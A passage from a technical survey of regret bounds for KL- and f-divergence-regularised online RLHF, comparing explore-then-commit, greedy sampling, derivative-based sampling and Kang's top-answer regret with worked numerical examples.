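Neither bound contains an explicit power of d, because both measure the difficulty of estimation by the rank r instead of the number of features. But 1/C_min is at least d, so the first bound includes a factor of at least d² and the second a factor of at least d^(4/3). With the best possible coverage, the first is of order d²√(ηrT), a modest improvement on the d^2.5 √T of greedy sampling. If 1/C_min is d², explore-then-commit is worse, with a factor of d⁴ compared with d³ for greedy sampling. The theorem also requires T to be at least of order dr/C_min⁴. For r = 1, this is at least 100,000 rounds with ten features and 10 billion with a hundred.

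Explore-then-commit draws both options from the same policy in every round, so its guarantee also holds, up to a constant, when regret counts both. The bounds don't show this advantage. Greedy sampling has no such guarantee, because its second option always comes from ρ.

### Penalties based on an f-divergence

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, return to Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1 and study a family of penalties of the form

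E_ref[f(π(a)/π_ref(a))],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the KL penalty used so far. Choosing −log x gives forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence. Choosing x log x + (x − 1)² adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty, which makes large increases in an option's probability much more expensive.

The best policy for a reward r has the form

π(a) = π_ref(a) · h(η(r(a) − λ)),

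where h is the inverse of the derivative f′ and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The theory covers only divergences for which this formula never gives a probability of zero. This excludes total variation and the chi-squared divergence on its own.

The slope of h determines how much an error in the reward changes the policy. Wu and colleagues prove that regret in a round is at most

η · C_f · E[(r̂(a) − r(a))²],

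where C_f is the largest value of h′/h over all options and all rewards in the convex hull of the class. The average is over the best policy for some mixture of r̂ and r. For the KL penalty, h is an exponential function, so C_f = 1 and this is the earlier quadratic bound.

The first of their two algorithms uses optimism. It draws one option from the current policy and one from the previous policy, fits the reward by maximum likelihood, and adds a bonus for uncertainty before computing the next policy. Its regret is of order η C_f · d_E · log(NT), so the bound still depends on the eluder dimension d_E, and the choice of divergence changes only the constant C_f.

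The second algorithm samples options in proportion to π_ref(a) · h′, without computing uncertainties. This favours options whose probability is most sensitive to errors in the reward. In some rounds it also favours high estimated rewards when sampling one option and low ones when sampling the other. Apart from the h′ weights, these rules together make the probability of choosing a pair proportional to 1/σ′(g), where g is the pair's estimated reward gap. Pairs with large gaps appear more often, by just enough to compensate for how little information each such comparison provides.

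With d reward parameters, the final policy of the second algorithm has a shortfall of order d/T as T tends to infinity, so d replaces both d_E and log N. This result describes only the limit, after the estimate has come close to the truth. It is not a regret bound and does not show how long the search for good options takes. The result formally assumes a finite class of rewards, but its proof requires parameters that vary continuously.

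In simulations with ten options and 25 reward weights, the derivative-based rule did best. Greedy sampling was competitive, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the regularised policy.

### Two divergences compared

The ratio h′/h depends only on x = π(a)/π_ref(a), the factor by which the policy changes an option's probability. The ratio is 1/(1 + 2x) for the mixed chi-squared penalty and x for forward KL. The table applies these formulas to the running example, in which A, B and C have rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0 and reference probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table's constants are computed for the true rewards only, so C_f for a whole class could be larger.

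| η | Mixed chi-squared: probability of A | Mixed chi-squared: constant | Forward KL: probability of A | Forward KL: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4.9 |

Forward KL can have a far larger constant when a good option is rare. In the class with one good option among 1,000 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy under forward KL at η = 5 raises the good option's probability from 0.1% to 80%. The constant is therefore about 800, so the number of options affects the bound through this constant as well as through the eluder dimension.

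Each divergence has its own target policy, so a smaller constant doesn't mean that the learner gets good answers sooner. At η = 5 in the running example, the target under the mixed penalty has an expected reward of 0.65, compared with 0.85 under forward KL and 0.92 under ordinary KL. Wu and colleagues find smaller shortfalls in simulations with the mixed penalty than with ordinary KL, but each shortfall is relative to that penalty's own target.

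The mixed penalty has another consequence, which follows from combining their analysis with the greedy proof in the previous section. Before simplification, the quadratic bound weights each squared error by π_ref(a) · h′. For the mixed penalty h′ = x/(1 + 2x), which is always less than 1/2. By the same variance argument as before, regret in a round is at most

(η/2) · E[(e(a) − e(c))²],

where e is the error of the fitted reward, a comes from π_ref and c comes from any past policy. Greedy sampling with a second option from π_ref makes exactly this kind of comparison. The rest of the greedy proof then gives regret of order η · log T · log(NT), with neither the eluder dimension nor a factor exponential in η.

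The exponential factor thus comes from the KL penalty, which lets the policy multiply an option's probability by as much as e^η. Under the mixed penalty the multiplier is at most 1 + η/2. This smaller multiplier makes learning easier but limits what the policy can achieve. With one good option among 1,000 and η = 50, the best policy under the mixed penalty chooses the good option only 2.4% of the time, compared with almost always under ordinary KL.

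### Regret that scores only the top answer

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) keeps the KL penalty and greedy sampling but measures top-answer regret, which Kang calls temperature-zero regret. In each round, this is the true reward of the best answer minus the true reward of the answer with the highest fitted reward. The options shown to people do not count towards it. If the fitted rewards in the running example are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, top-answer regret is zero because A is still first, although the Gibbs policy for these rewards is slightly wrong.

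This measure suits a system that uses a reward model to choose among candidate answers. It is less suitable for a language model that samples its answers, because finding the highest-ranked of all possible texts is infeasible.

Apart from realizability, the main theorem has two conditions:

1. The reward class is compact, so a finite number of candidates can approximate all of it to any given accuracy, and each reward is continuous in the answer.
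2. Under every candidate reward, the best answer to almost every prompt leads all others by at least some Δ_min > 0.

Expected top-answer regret then stays below a constant, however long the algorithm runs, because rounds with a wrong top answer become exponentially rare.

Two candidates that differ by less than Δ_min/2 everywhere have the same top answers. Since the class is compact, it contains only finitely many sets of top answers, and a candidate with positive regret can't be arbitrarily close to the true reward. If both options came from π_ref, the expected log-loss of every such candidate would therefore exceed that of the true reward by at least some constant γ₀ > 0.

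The greedy learner in this setting draws both options from its current Gibbs policy. Kang centres the rewards so that their average under π_ref is zero. If they then lie in [−B, B], the policy gives every option at least e^(−2ηB) times its reference probability, and every pair at least e^(−4ηB) times. The difference in expected loss is therefore still at least γ = e^(−4ηB) γ₀. A concentration inequality shows that a candidate with positive regret has the best fit after t comparisons with probability at most

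2N e^(−ct), where c = γ² / (128(log 2 + 2B)²).

N is the number of candidates needed to cover the class to accuracy γ/32. Summing over all rounds gives a finite total of about

Δ_max · (1 + log(2N))/c,

where Δ_max is the largest possible loss in a round. So log N remains, though at a fixed accuracy that does not depend on T. The eluder dimension is replaced by 1/γ₀², which reflects the gap and the coverage of π_ref, and by a likelihood-ratio factor of e^(8ηB).

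### How large is the constant?

The running example, with three answers and six candidate orderings, satisfies both conditions with a gap of 0.4. Here B is 0.68 and γ₀ is about 0.018. Even for this small problem, the constant is about 1.3 billion at η = 1 and 4 × 10^18 at η = 5.

Kang also considers a fixed set of comparisons in which both options come from π_ref. The bound on expected regret then has no likelihood-ratio factor and falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. In the example, the bound becomes informative after about 4 million comparisons. A direct calculation of how often a wrong ordering fits best puts expected regret below 0.0001 after 2,000, so most of the bound's constant comes from the general-purpose proof.

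The result is consistent with the lower bound of order K log T for a finite set of options. That bound applies when regret includes the inferior options the learner has to keep showing, whereas top-answer regret ignores them. The learner can therefore make an informative comparison in every round, so its probability of error falls exponentially instead of staying near 1/t. The lower bound of order ηK log T for KL-regularised regret also doesn't apply, because that regret includes small errors in the policy's probabilities that leave the top answer unchanged.

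The constant in Kang's bound still depends on the number of answers. For K unrelated answers and a uniform π_ref, log N grows in proportion to K, up to logarithmic factors. Each answer appears in only about 2/K of the comparisons, so γ₀ shrinks like 1/K. The constant therefore grows roughly like K³. The minimum gap is also essential. If the rewards of two answers differ by 1/√T, no learner can reliably identify the better one within T rounds, and top-answer regret is of order √T.

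### The gap condition

Kang requires the gap for every candidate in the class, which is a restrictive condition. If the rewards vary continuously with a set of weights, any path between two candidates with different top answers must pass through a tie, which the condition forbids. So in a connected class, such as all linear rewards with weights in a ball, the condition holds only if every candidate has the same top answers, and then the learner has nothing to learn. The theorem is informative only for classes made up of separate pieces, such as finite ones.

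The argument appears to work even if only the true reward has a gap. A candidate whose top answer to a prompt is wrong then differs from the true reward by at least Δ_min/2 on some option for that prompt, and compactness still keeps the loss of such candidates above the true reward's loss. This weaker condition would allow linear and neural classes.

Kang's simulation fits this weaker version better than the published theorem. It uses six answers and a reward with 25 unknown weights. The class includes a reward function that is zero for every answer, which violates the second condition, but the true reward has a gap of at least 0.27 on all 20,000 prompts. For η between 1 and 3, cumulative top-answer regret levelled off after roughly 100 rounds. Kang's program rejected 46 randomly generated problems before it found one with a gap of at least 0.2 on every prompt, so such problems were uncommon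 even with six answers.
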